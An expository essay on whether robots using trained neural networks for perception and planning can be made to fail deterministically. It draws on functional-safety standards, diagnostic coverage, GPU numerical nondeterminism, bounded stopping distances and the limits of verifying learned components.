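# Whether physical systems that use learned perception and planning can be made to fail deterministically

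## What functional safety requires of a machine that can fail

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly. Examples include railway signalling and the interlock that stops a saw when someone opens the guard. Engineers in most industries work from one parent standard, IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began issuing in 1998 and revised in 2010. The basic idea is that a protective system must either work correctly or fail in a predictable, safe way. Robots, vehicles and other machines increasingly use trained neural networks to perceive their surroundings and plan their movements, and it is hard to make these networks fail predictably and safely.

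Some protection falls outside functional safety. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, compares two ways of dealing with an electric motor that may overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power is functional safety, because it has to respond correctly to an input. Insulation that withstands the heat covers the same hazard but is not functional safety, because nothing has to operate for it to work.

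The guide also gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. Hazard analysis leads to the requirement that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. This is a safety function, which brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a particular hazardous event. In a safe state the risk of harm is tolerable, which here means that the blade is at rest. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover.

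### Random and systematic failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the first edition's vocabulary, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to perform a required function. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, and a failure is the end of the unit's ability to perform the function. In the blade machine, a weak spring in the cover switch is a fault. If the switch then signals that the cover is closed when it is open, that is an error, and if the blade keeps turning, the safety function has failed. Which term applies also depends on the level of description, since a failed switch is a fault in the larger interlock.

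*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines failure more broadly, adding operation in any way other than as required. This addition matters for neural networks because a broken relay usually stops doing something, whereas a network keeps producing answers, some of them wrong.

The IEC divides failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a cracked solder joint or a dried-out capacitor. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but the failure rate across many parts is steady enough to estimate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, such as a programming mistake or a hazard that the specification leaves out, and only a change to the design, the process or the documentation removes it. Replacing the failed unit with an identical one doesn't fix the problem, and an engineer can reproduce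 the failure by recreating its cause.

To quantify random hardware failures, engineers take failure rates from manufacturers or databases, treat each rate as constant over the part's working life, and add up the rates of dangerous failures in a channel (a set of elements that performs the function independently). If the total is too high, they add a second channel. Suppose that each of two channels fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in a million hours, and that engineers test both every 1,000 hours and repair any that has failed. If the channels fail independently, both will be down together at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is a thousandth of the rate for one channel.

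That result depends mostly on the channels failing independently. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as heat or a voltage surge, disables several redundant channels together. If 2% of each channel's dangerous failures have a common cause, the combined rate rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. At 10% it is about 10⁻⁷, and the gain from redundancy falls from a thousandfold to tenfold. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, also states that redundancy loses nearly all its benefit at around 10%. It describes a checklist that machine builders use to justify assuming 2%. The checklist awards points for measures such as physically separating the channels or building them on different technologies.

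No such arithmetic exists for systematic failures. According to IEC's vocabulary, engineers cannot usually quantify this side of a system's integrity, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to the failures. Redundancy does not help much either, because two channels running the same software contain the same mistake. The defence is disciplined development, which means written requirements, reviews, tests that trace back to each requirement, and control over every later change.

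A British Health and Safety Executive study, summarised in IEC (2022), shows how much depends on this discipline. Of 34 incidents involving control systems, 44% had their primary cause in the specification, 15% in design and implementation, and 6% in installation and commissioning. More than 60% of the failures were therefore present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery, and the percentages would surely differ elsewhere. Still, wrong or missing requirements were the largest single category, and no failure-rate database would have revealed them.

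### Listing what can go wrong

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list each component's failure modes, the ways its output can depart from the requirement. For each mode, they work out the effect on the machine, classify the mode as safe or dangerous, and estimate its share of the component's failure rate. Hauke and colleagues note that, by convention, engineers count half of all failures as dangerous when they have no better information.

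A safety laser scanner is a good example because many mobile robots carry one. *Laser scanner*, a description by the manufacturer Dold, explains how it works. The scanner sends out light pulses, which a rotating mirror spreads across the area, and calculates the distance to an object from the time its reflection takes to return. For a person three metres away, the round trip takes about 20 nanoseconds. If the object is inside the protective field, a zone defined by the installer, the scanner's safety outputs stop the machine. These outputs carry a voltage only while the field is clear, so a cut cable also stops the machine.

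| Failure mode | Effect if nothing detects it | Type | Check and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage disappears | Both safety outputs drop to zero and the machine stops | Safe | None necessary, because the stop follows from the wiring |
| Dirt on the optics cover weakens the light | The scanner may miss a person in dark clothing | Dangerous | The scanner measures contamination of the cover and switches its outputs off above a limit |
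| One safety output stays on because of a short circuit | That output can no longer pass on a stop command | Dangerous | The scanner briefly switches each output off and reads back the result; the other output stops the machine |

The rows are a simplified illustration, and a manufacturer's own analysis has far more of them. The upkeep they imply is ordinary. SICK's *microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), the manual for one widely sold type, has sections on cleaning and calibrating the optics cover and on the timing of the output test. The product standard for these scanners, which CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019) adopts for Europe, already supplies part of the list in a catalogue of single electrical faults, and it includes a test of performance under fault conditions. A newer edition from IEC (2025) has replaced the 2018 text that CENELEC adopted.

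Conventional engineers do not always have a complete list of failure modes either. IEC reserves the label "low complexity" for systems in which every component has well-defined failure modes and engineers can completely determine the behaviour under fault. Its example is a limit switch that cuts power to a motor through a relay. For most programmable systems, the 2004 guide says, determining every failure mode is impossible in practice. The 1997 draft avoids the concept of "fail safe" on the ground that it suits only fairly simple equipment. A scanner with processors inside is already more complex than that, but its designers can still reason from the physics of known parts, inject faults one at a time and observe the outputs.

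### How rarely, and how fast

Once the dangerous failure modes have rates, engineers can express the value of the automatic checks as a single number. Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures, weighted by rate, that the checks detect:

DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D

Here λ_DD is the rate of each detected dangerous failure, and λ_D is the rate of each dangerous failure, detected or not. If a single channel has a total dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and 90% coverage, undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. ISO 13849, the machinery standard that Hauke and colleagues explain, groups coverage into four broad levels. Coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% to below 90% as low, from 90% to below 99% as medium, and 99% or above as high. Both sums require a rate for every failure mode, which is easy to overlook when quoting a coverage figure for a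 component whose failure rates are unknown.

A safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, specifies how dependable a safety function must be. For functions that operate continuously or must act more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
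| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

In the example above, the checks move the channel from the SIL 1 band to the SIL 2 band. Each level also brings stricter demands on redundancy and on the development process, so the channel's failure rate alone does not qualify it for SIL 2. IEC introduced the levels largely because of systematic failures, for which a failure rate is of little use. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to brake, so a SIL quoted for a scanner or a piece of software refers only to the functions it could serve.

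The intervals in the table are long for one robot but much shorter for a fleet. A hundred robots running around the clock accumulate about 876,000 hours in a year. At the highest failure rate SIL 2 allows, that fleet would have nearly one dangerous failure of the safety function each year. The failure can injure someone only if a person is in the way before it is found and repaired.

The machine must also detect a fault, command the stop and come to rest before the fault can cause harm. According to Hauke and colleagues, a check counts only if a safe state follows in time after it detects a dangerous failure. How often the check must run depends on the architecture. With one channel, it has to find a failure before the safety function is next needed. They consider a test rate of 100 times the demand rate sufficient; at 25 times, the probability of failure rises by about 10%. With two channels,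 the check has to find the first failure before a second occurs. That usually takes a long time, so for some relay outputs a test every month or even every year is enough.

### What the assessor examines and signs

An independent assessor makes the final judgement on a safety function. IEC defines a functional safety assessment as an evidence-based investigation to judge the functional safety a system has achieved. The assessor can be a person, department or outside organisation, and the standard requires more independence from the developers at higher SILs. For many products, the assessor is a certification body.

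Most of the evidence is documentation. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, divides the safety work into eight steps, from hazard analysis through safety requirements to testing, maintenance and certification. The assessor reads what each step has produced and checks that every hazard has a safety function or some other measure against it, that every requirement has a test, and that every failure rate and claim of diagnostic coverage has a justification. Developers increasingly combine this material in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

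The final sign-off covers a specific safety function, at a given safety integrity level, on given equipment under stated conditions. If any of these changes, someone has to work out what the change affects. Sign-off is hard to get for AI inside a safety function, and some standards forbid using AI there.

### Learned perception and learned planning

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In a perception network, the input is an image and the output is a list of objects, each with a label, a position and usually a score. To train one, people draw boxes around the objects in many thousands of pictures and label each box "person", "pallet" and so on. A training program then gradually adjusts the parameters until the network's output agrees with the labels as often as possible. After that, the parameters stay fixed and the network processes unlabelled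 images.

A perception network learns what makes a group of pixels a person from examples, not from a definition written by an engineer. According to the National Academies, the data specify how a learned component should function, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network handles inputs between the examples sensibly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, similarly notes that learned functions depend less on a specification and more on observed data than conventional software does. This is awkward for functional safety because its main defence against systematic failures begins with a written requirement, and much of the requirement for a learned component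 exists only as examples.

A learned planner decides where the machine goes next. It takes a description of the surroundings and a destination, and outputs either a path or a speed and steering angle. Developers may train it to imitate recordings of skilled drivers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score might reward fast deliveries and penalise collisions. Either way, developers have to test the planner to find out how it behaves in situations outside its training.

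Developers can connect these parts in two ways. In a modular pipeline, perception, planning and motor control are separate components that pass results to one another in a format engineers have defined, such as a list of people with positions and speeds. An engineer can inspect that list and identify ways it could fail, such as a missing person, a position that is half a metre off, or a late report. An end-to-end network computes steering and speed directly from camera images in one trained calculation. It can use much of the image information that such a list leaves out, such as a worker's hesitation. However, its intermediate values need not correspond to anything like "a person at three metres", so engineers have far fewer identifiable failure modes to analyse. Many real systems combine elements of both designs.

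### The warehouse robot

One example is a mobile robot that carries goods through a warehouse where people work. It travels at 2 m/s, faster than a person walks. A neural network turns its camera images into a list of people, forklifts and pallets with their positions. A second network, the learned planner, uses this list and the next destination to set the robot's path and speed several times a second. The design is modular, so an engineer can inspect what passes from one network to the other.

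The robot also carries a safety laser scanner, whose wiring to the brakes bypasses both networks. When anything enters the protective field ahead, the scanner's outputs switch off and the robot brakes to a standstill, whatever the planner has commanded. The safe state is standing still with the brakes applied. The field must reach far enough ahead for the robot to stop within it. The scanner covers only one flat plane a little above the floor.

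Suppose a worker crouches beside a pallet to pick up a dropped label, and the camera network detects only the pallet. No component has broken. The network is using the parameters the developers released, the processor has computed correctly, and the robot keeps driving along a planned path that would be fine if nobody were there. The robot stops if the worker's leg is in the scanner's plane, but if the hazard is a load hanging above that plane, the cameras may be the only sensors that can detect it.

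Engineers can state in advance most of what may go wrong with the scanner, roughly how often, and what the robot will do next. They have no comparable list or rates for the camera network and the planner. Can they still make such a robot fail deterministically? Would that mean knowing the causes of its failures in advance, or only knowing what state the robot will end up in after one?

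## What "deterministic" can mean when a system fails

Engineers use "deterministic" for at least four properties: repeatable computation, systematic failure, foreseeable failure and bounded failure. A machine can have some of these without the others.

A computation is repeatable if the same input and internal state always give the same output. Whether a system is repeatable therefore depends on what counts as input. The essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a server that answers many users at once. The server may be repeatable if the input is all the requests it processes together. But each user controls only one of those requests, and may get different answers to the same question if the other requests change.

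The Bureau of Indian Standards uses the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure, which is a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". "Deterministic" here describes only the link between a failure and its cause, and the cause need not be known beforehand. Programmers, for example, discover most software bugs only after the bugs have had some effect.

A failure is foreseeable if engineers can list its triggering conditions before anyone uses the system. For a machine to fail only in foreseeable ways, a list made in advance must contain the trigger of every failure that will ever occur.

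A failure is bounded if there is a small, specified set of states S and a specified time T such that the whole system is in S no later than T after the failure, whatever sequence of outputs the component produces. Because the bound holds for every possible sequence, engineers who have established it do not have to know which outputs the component will produce, or why.

### The argument from non-determinism

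A common argument against neural networks in safety functions runs as follows:

1. A safety function must behave deterministically.
2. Neural networks do not behave deterministically.
3. Therefore, a safety function cannot use a neural network.

People often state only part of the argument. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, writes that AI systems "may exhibit non-deterministic behavior" and draws the milder conclusion that traditional functional safety may not cover all their risks. The full argument is valid only if "deterministic" means the same thing in both premises, so it helps to test the argument with each meaning in turn.

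If "deterministic" means repeatable, premise 2 is false for most trained networks, at least as mathematics. Once developers freeze the parameters, a network is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons. The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that people often call the outputs of AI systems non-predictable or probabilistic "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". Premise 1 is also false in this sense, because engineers have long built safety functions out of relays that fail at random.

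If "deterministic" refers to systematic failure, premise 2 is again false, because a network's mistakes come from its design and training. Premise 1 would also be a strange demand, since no standard requires a safety function to have systematic failures.

If "deterministic" means foreseeable, premise 2 is nearly true, because nobody can list in advance everything that will make a trained network fail. But premise 1 then requires more than functional safety requires of conventional equipment. The IEC's guide acknowledges that engineers cannot determine every failure mode of most programmable systems.

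The remaining sense is bounded failure, and in this sense premise 1 is true, or very nearly, because the purpose of a safety function is to get the machine into a safe state in time. Premise 2 is then indefinite, because whether a failure is bounded depends on the equipment around the network. The argument seems convincing because readers take premise 1 in the bounded sense and premise 2 in the foreseeable sense, but the conclusion does not follow from those two claims.

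A defender could reply that "deterministic" was only a loose word for "predictable", and that the real complaint is that nobody can foresee the failures. This argument is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If engineers cannot list all of a network's failures, they cannot justify it the way they justify a scanner, and something else has to cover the unlisted failures. The argument justifies a ban only if nothing else can cover them.

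Repeatable networks still look random to the people who use them because the input images vary by chance. When the camera network's parameters are frozen, the set F of images on which it misses a person is fixed. But lamps flicker and sensors add noise, so a camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same pixels twice, even when a worker stands still. If the images lie near the edge of F, the network may detect the worker in one frame and miss them in the next, although every computation is repeatable. The probability of a miss is P(X ∈ F), where X is a random image of a person in the warehouse. The Bureau of Indian Standards accordingly describes many trained systems as deterministic in use but notes that engineers typically characterise their performance statistically.

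All this assumes that the parameters stay frozen. A network that keeps learning in operation changes its own state, and F changes with it. In the Bureau's example classification, developers must finish training before use wherever AI can affect a safety function.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Premise 2 is partly true even when "deterministic" means repeatable, because the software and hardware that run a network can introduce variation that the mathematics lacks. This variation usually starts with rounding. Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a format keeps three digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240. The exact sum is 1238. Thinking Machines Lab summed eight numbers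 that add up to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

Each output of a network layer is a sum of this kind, often over thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides the work among many cores. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition varies from run to run. This is usually not why AI outputs vary, though many people think it is, because most libraries now combine the partial sums in a fixed order, which barely slows most operations. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results that were identical down to the last bit.

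Results can still vary with the choice of kernel, the small GPU program that carries out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. A given kernel normally adds in the same order every time, but a library contains many kernels and picks whichever should be fastest. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) points out that the resulting differences are small and consistent, although many researchers have modelled them as random noise. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device typically repeats its results, but two generations of GPU are not guaranteed to use the same kernel. A network that passed its tests in a data centre may therefore produce slightly different numbers on the robot.

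Some frameworks time several kernels before running and keep the fastest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports earlier experiments that traced differing outputs for the same input to this auto-tuning. A robot that auto-tuned at every start-up could run a slightly different calculation each time. Developers can prevent this by choosing the kernels once, storing the choice with the network, and testing on the robot's type of processor. They give up some speed and have to test again if they change the hardware.

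Batch size matters for the same reason. GPUs are more efficient when they process several inputs together, and the library may use one kernel for a batch of four and another for a batch of three. If the robot batches the images from four cameras and one camera drops a frame, the arithmetic for the other three images can change. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define the property that rules this out. A kernel K is batch-invariant if, for every input x and any two batches B and B′ that contain it,

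K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ, bit for bit,

where i and j are the positions of x in the two batches. Among 83 published kernels that AI agents had written and to which the test applied, 19 violated it. Bao and colleagues then made batch invariance a condition of acceptance while agents were writing new kernels. The share that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speed-up.

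Tiny numerical differences can grow in a language model because each word it produces affects the choice of the next. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, on a setting that always selects the most probable next word, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these kernels lengthened a 26-second job to 42 seconds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

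Perception networks seem less sensitive. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on one chip with two sets of kernels. The numerical outputs differed on all 1,000 images, but no labels changed. Such differences matter only when two answers have nearly equal scores, as *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) also observes for medical images. For the warehouse robot, that would happen when a worker's detection score is right at the threshold.

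Developers can remove even these discrepancies by converting the network to 8-bit integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total doesn't overflow, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. After the conversion, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra got byte-identical outputs from four different small computers and both sets of kernels, and the network ran faster. But the conversion also changed the network's labels on 2.7% of the images, and those of two larger networks on 8.0% and 6.8%, so developers have to test the integer version itself.

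The processor can also affect the result. Some x86 chips store the sum of two products in 16 bits and cap it at 32,767. They would cap 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900, so the result again depends on order, because order can change which products the chip pairs.

### Random sampling and message order

Some planners are random by design. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement that suits the sensor data. A language-model planner usually draws each word of its plan from a probability distribution. The simplest way to make this randomness repeatable is to generate the random numbers from a seed and log the seed, which adds almost no overhead.

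Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, went further with robot arms. They used a refinement method whose only source of randomness is the initial noise, and replaced that noise with one constant set of numbers chosen by trial and error. Performance improved on 46 of 51 tasks. On real robots, the search for the constant took fewer than 150 trial runs per task.

Race conditions arise between programs. Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), in which components such as perception and planning exchange messages without waiting for one another. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) explains that the order in which the components run depends on execution times and network delays. Suppose the planner starts just after the newest list of people arrives in one run, and just before it arrives in another. In the second run,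 the planner uses a list that is, say, 100 milliseconds older. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm in that time, so someone standing straight ahead is 20 cm closer than the list indicates, although no component has malfunctioned.

Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) eliminate such races in *One Behavior, Out of Order* by having every component read its inputs and write its outputs at predefined instants. The application then has only one behaviour for given inputs. This adds delay, because a result that is ready early has to wait.

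Developers can also test for remaining races. In *RSLCPP* (2026), each component of a test system keeps a running number that depends on everything it has processed and on the order and timing of that processing. If two runs with the same inputs end with different numbers, a race has occurred somewhere.

### Answers that come too late

Detecting a person accurately doesn't help if the result arrives too late for the robot to avoid them. Engineers therefore look for a program's worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long it can take on given hardware. The Bureau of Indian Standards says that this analysis and a guaranteed maximum cycle time are conventional techniques that also apply to AI components. Neural networks have an advantage here because they rarely contain branches, and a typical camera network performs the same multiplications whatever the image shows. Language-model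 planners are an exception because the length of the plan varies, so developers have to cap it.

The difficulty comes mostly from the hardware. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, explains that caches, pipelines and layers of memory give execution times a long tail, in which a few rare runs take far longer than the rest. Engineers therefore struggle to find an upper limit on execution time that is both correct and tight. A very cautious limit reserves computing time that the robot will almost never use. Giving the network its own processor removes some of the variation, but that processor will often be idle.

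The other option is to tolerate late answers up to a specified limit. A weakly-hard constraint requires that at least m of any k consecutive runs meet their deadline, or that no more than a certain number in a row miss it. Engineers must also decide what the machine does when an answer is late. Under a "hold" policy it repeats the last command, and under a "zero" policy it sets the command to zero.

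Suppose the warehouse robot's planner issues a command every 100 milliseconds and may miss up to three deadlines in a row. With "hold", the robot may follow an outdated command for an extra 300 milliseconds. At full speed it travels 60 cm in that time, which engineers have to add to the stopping distance. With "zero", the robot brakes if the command sets its speed, but rolls if the command sets motor torque.

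Xu and colleagues argue for calculating how far a pattern of missed deadlines can push the machine from its intended path, rather than treating each miss as a failure in itself. This sets a bound on the whole system's deviation instead of requiring the component to meet every deadline. Their reason is that a miss with little effect on a straight aisle could be serious in the middle of a sharp turn.

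### Three hard cases

| Case | Repeatable | Systematic | Foreseeable | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen network misses the same crouching worker every time | Yes | Yes | Only if someone thought of the posture | Only if something else stops the robot |
| A relay's contacts weld shut at a random moment | No | No | The kind of failure is, the moment is not | Yes, given a second relay and a check |
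| A planner samples its speed below a fixed safe limit | Only with a stored seed | Yes, in its tendency | No | Yes, for the hazards the limit covers |

The network that misses the crouching worker is perfectly repeatable. An engineer who replays the image 1,000 times will get the same wrong answer every time. Every robot in the fleet has the same fault, and a second copy of the network used as a backup would miss the worker too. Repeatability can even make matters worse by making consecutive misses more likely. If a network missed the worker at random in half of all frames, independently each time, it would miss ten frames in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas the frozen network can miss all ten every time.

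The relay is almost the opposite. It isn't repeatable, because a command that cut the power yesterday can do nothing today if the contacts have welded together. The weld does change the relay's internal state, but if unknown physical changes count as part of the state, nearly every machine is repeatable and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Assessors still accept relays because engineers know how they fail and roughly how often, and because a second relay in series and regular checks protect against this failure.

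The sampling planner's failures do not fit neatly into either of IEC's two kinds. The planner may draw a dangerously high speed by chance, but no part has degraded, and only a change to the design or training would remove the tendency to draw it. The failure is therefore systematic, even though nobody can predict when it will next occur. Engineers can bound the result without settling how to classify the failure.

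Suppose an ordinary program caps the planner's speed at 2 m/s, the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react to the scanner, and it brakes at 1.5 m/s². Its longest stopping distance is then

2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.9 m,

whatever sequence of speeds the planner draws. If the scanner's protective field extends more than 1.9 m ahead, the robot will stop short of any stationary object that the scanner detects at the edge of the field. (It would need a longer field for someone walking towards it.) The planner's probabilities do not appear in the calculation at all.

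The Bureau of Indian Standards calls this arrangement a safety cage and describes two problems with it. A simple limit on the output is usually not enough, because a moving robot has inertia and cannot respond instantly, so the limit has to account for its speed and position. If the limit is too strict, the planner ends up imitating the limiter, and there was little point in training it. Exponent recommends much the same approach, with caps on speed and force, minimum stopping distances and predefined safe states.

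### What the assessor needs, and from which part

If a safety function relies on the camera network, the assessor needs the network's computation to be repeatable and to finish within a known time. Repeatability makes a component's test results more useful, though it does not necessarily make the component fail less often. Huang and colleagues note that non-repeatable behaviour makes faults hard to reproduce and tests unreliable. With a repeatable network, engineers can replay an incident on the bench and run the corrected version on identical images. The assessor has little reason to insist that the learned planner be repeatable if an independent limit makes all its outputs safe, because the safety argument then does not depend on what the planner does.

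The assessor also has to treat the network's mistakes as systematic. Foreseeability would be the most useful property. Engineers can largely foresee the laser scanner's failures, but not those of a network that learned from examples.

The assessor needs the whole robot's failures to be bounded. Engineers still have to foresee failures, but mostly in the parts that aren't learned. The 1.9 m figure assumes that the brakes work, that the floor has enough grip, that the scanner reports the obstacle in time, and that no output from the planner can override the speed cap. Someone has to list the ways each assumption could fail, and engineers already know how to do that for brakes, scanners and short conventional programs.

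## Why a trained network has no complete list of failure causes

Engineers can list the ways a trained network's output may be wrong, because they define the output's format, but they cannot make a complete list of the causes. In the analysis of the laser scanner, by contrast, each failure mode came with a physical cause, such as dirt or a short circuit, and a check that detects it.

### Listing failures by output

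The warehouse robot's camera network sends the planner a list of objects, each with a class and a position. Each object in front of the robot either has an entry or is missing, and each entry either matches a real object or is false. A matching entry may have the wrong class or position. The list may also arrive late, or the network may keep sending an old one. Any wrong output is some combination of these six failure modes. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), a paper on automated driving, adds unreliable confidence estimates, which matter if the list includes a score for each object.

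The same reasoning applies to the planner, which either outputs a path or doesn't. A path may be infeasible, meaning the robot cannot physically follow it, or feasible but unsafe. Even when each path is acceptable, the robot may make no progress if each new path reverses the last. *WildOS* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, counts this as persistent oscillation when a robot stays within a 10-metre radius for over 60 seconds without getting closer to its goal.

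| Component | Failure mode | Example | Effect if nothing else intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Missed object | A crouching worker has no entry | The robot drives at the worker |
| Camera network | False object | A reflection appears as a pallet | The robot stops needlessly |
| Camera network | Wrong position | A worker appears 50 cm too far away | The robot brakes too late |
| Camera network | Wrong class | A worker appears as a pallet | The planner expects the worker to stay still |
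| Camera network | Late output | The list is 300 milliseconds old | The robot has already travelled 60 cm |
| Camera network | Frozen output | The same list repeats after a camera fault | The robot ignores anyone who has just arrived |
| Planner | Unsafe path | The path cuts a corner as a worker comes round it | The robot hits the worker |
| Planner | Infeasible path | The turn is too tight at 2 m/s | The robot swings wide |
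| Planner | No path | Pallets block the aisle | The robot waits |
| Planner | Oscillation | The path switches between left and right of a pallet | The robot blocks the aisle, and workers cannot tell where it will go |

Similar faults are worth listing in separate rows because their effects can differ. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compared how learned robot-arm controllers behaved when a camera image went black and when it froze. After a freeze, the commands at first resembled the correct ones, then diverged as the image became outdated. Freezing produced more extreme joint movements, but a blackout could make the arm more likely to drop an object, depending on which camera had failed.

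Designers can sometimes choose which failure mode a planner has. *STITCHER* (2025) reports that, in tests of conventional planners, one that strictly enforced every constraint never produced a colliding path and failed only by finding no path, in an environment with narrow corridors. Planners that only penalise collisions can give up safety for other goals, as can a planner trained on a score that rewards fast deliveries.

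### From failure modes to causes

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes missed detections to poor generalisation, degraded input and timing errors between components. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) includes a table for a pedestrian detector, similar to a failure modes and effects analysis, that lists causes such as a lack of robustness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to tools, organisations and attackers. These categories help developers choose countermeasures, but an engineer can't use them to identify where in a warehouse the camera network will miss a worker because it generalises poorly.

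The difficulty is easier to see with the set F of images on which the network misses a person. An engineer writes down conditions C₁, …, Cₙ, each of which describes a set of images. The list is complete if

F ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ.

The single condition "any image" would make the list complete. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) similarly notes that engineers can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to their list. For a safety argument, engineers must also be able to recognise each condition in advance and protect people when it occurs, without ruling out most of the warehouse. "A crouching worker in a dark jacket beside a black pallet" is specific enough, but it covers only a very small part of F.

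A reasonable failure condition may also have no clear boundary. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise learned driving planners tolerate in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was too strict for four of them, so one hazard entry for "sensor noise" was inadequate.

### Four obstacles to verification

ISO/IEC (2024), the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, describes four obstacles to verifying a learned component.

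The first reason is the lack of a prior specification. Training data take its place, so developers have no individual requirements against which to trace the network's behaviour. For example, if the people who labelled the training images drew boxes around everyone on foot but not around forklift drivers, the network may ignore a driver leaning out of the cab, and this would violate no written requirement.

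The second obstacle is that developers cannot separate the effects of different safety measures. In conventional software, they usually address each risk with its own measure and test each measure separately. In a network, all the measures share the same parameters, and ISO/IEC warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others.

A hypothetical detector with two parameters shows how this can happen. It measures the height h of a shape and the amount c of high-visibility colour, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a person when a weighted sum exceeds 1. At first the sum is 2h + c, and the detector misses a crouching worker. The developers add pictures of crouching workers in orange vests to the training data. In these pictures, height is less useful for detecting people and colour is more useful, so retraining changes the sum to 1.5h + 1.5c.

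| Worker | h | c | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching, orange vest | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9, missed | 1.05, detected |
| Standing, dark clothes | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2, detected | 0.9, missed |

Retraining has fixed one error and created another. A real network has far more parameters, so training may well find values that suit both workers, but the developers have to repeat all their tests to find out whether it has.

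The third obstacle is limited test coverage. Testers of conventional software examine the structure of the problem and of the program, which correspond fairly well. For example, a program that brakes for obstacles closer than 1.9 m has two branches, and a few tests around 1.9 m cover both. A camera network performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so testing it on one image runs almost all its code but gives little evidence of how it will handle the next image.

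Testers can instead vary the scene. If 20 features, such as lighting, posture and clothing, can each take five values, there are 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about three million years. Fewer than a hundred well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from any two features, but they may miss failures that need three or more features together.

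The last obstacle is that a network can seem unpredictable, because small changes in its input can have large effects. The National Academies describe a 2018 experiment in which carefully designed stickers made a network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An engineer who tests a simple distance check at 1.5 m and 1.7 m can infer the result at 1.6 m, but a network that classifies two pictures correctly may still misclassify a picture between them.

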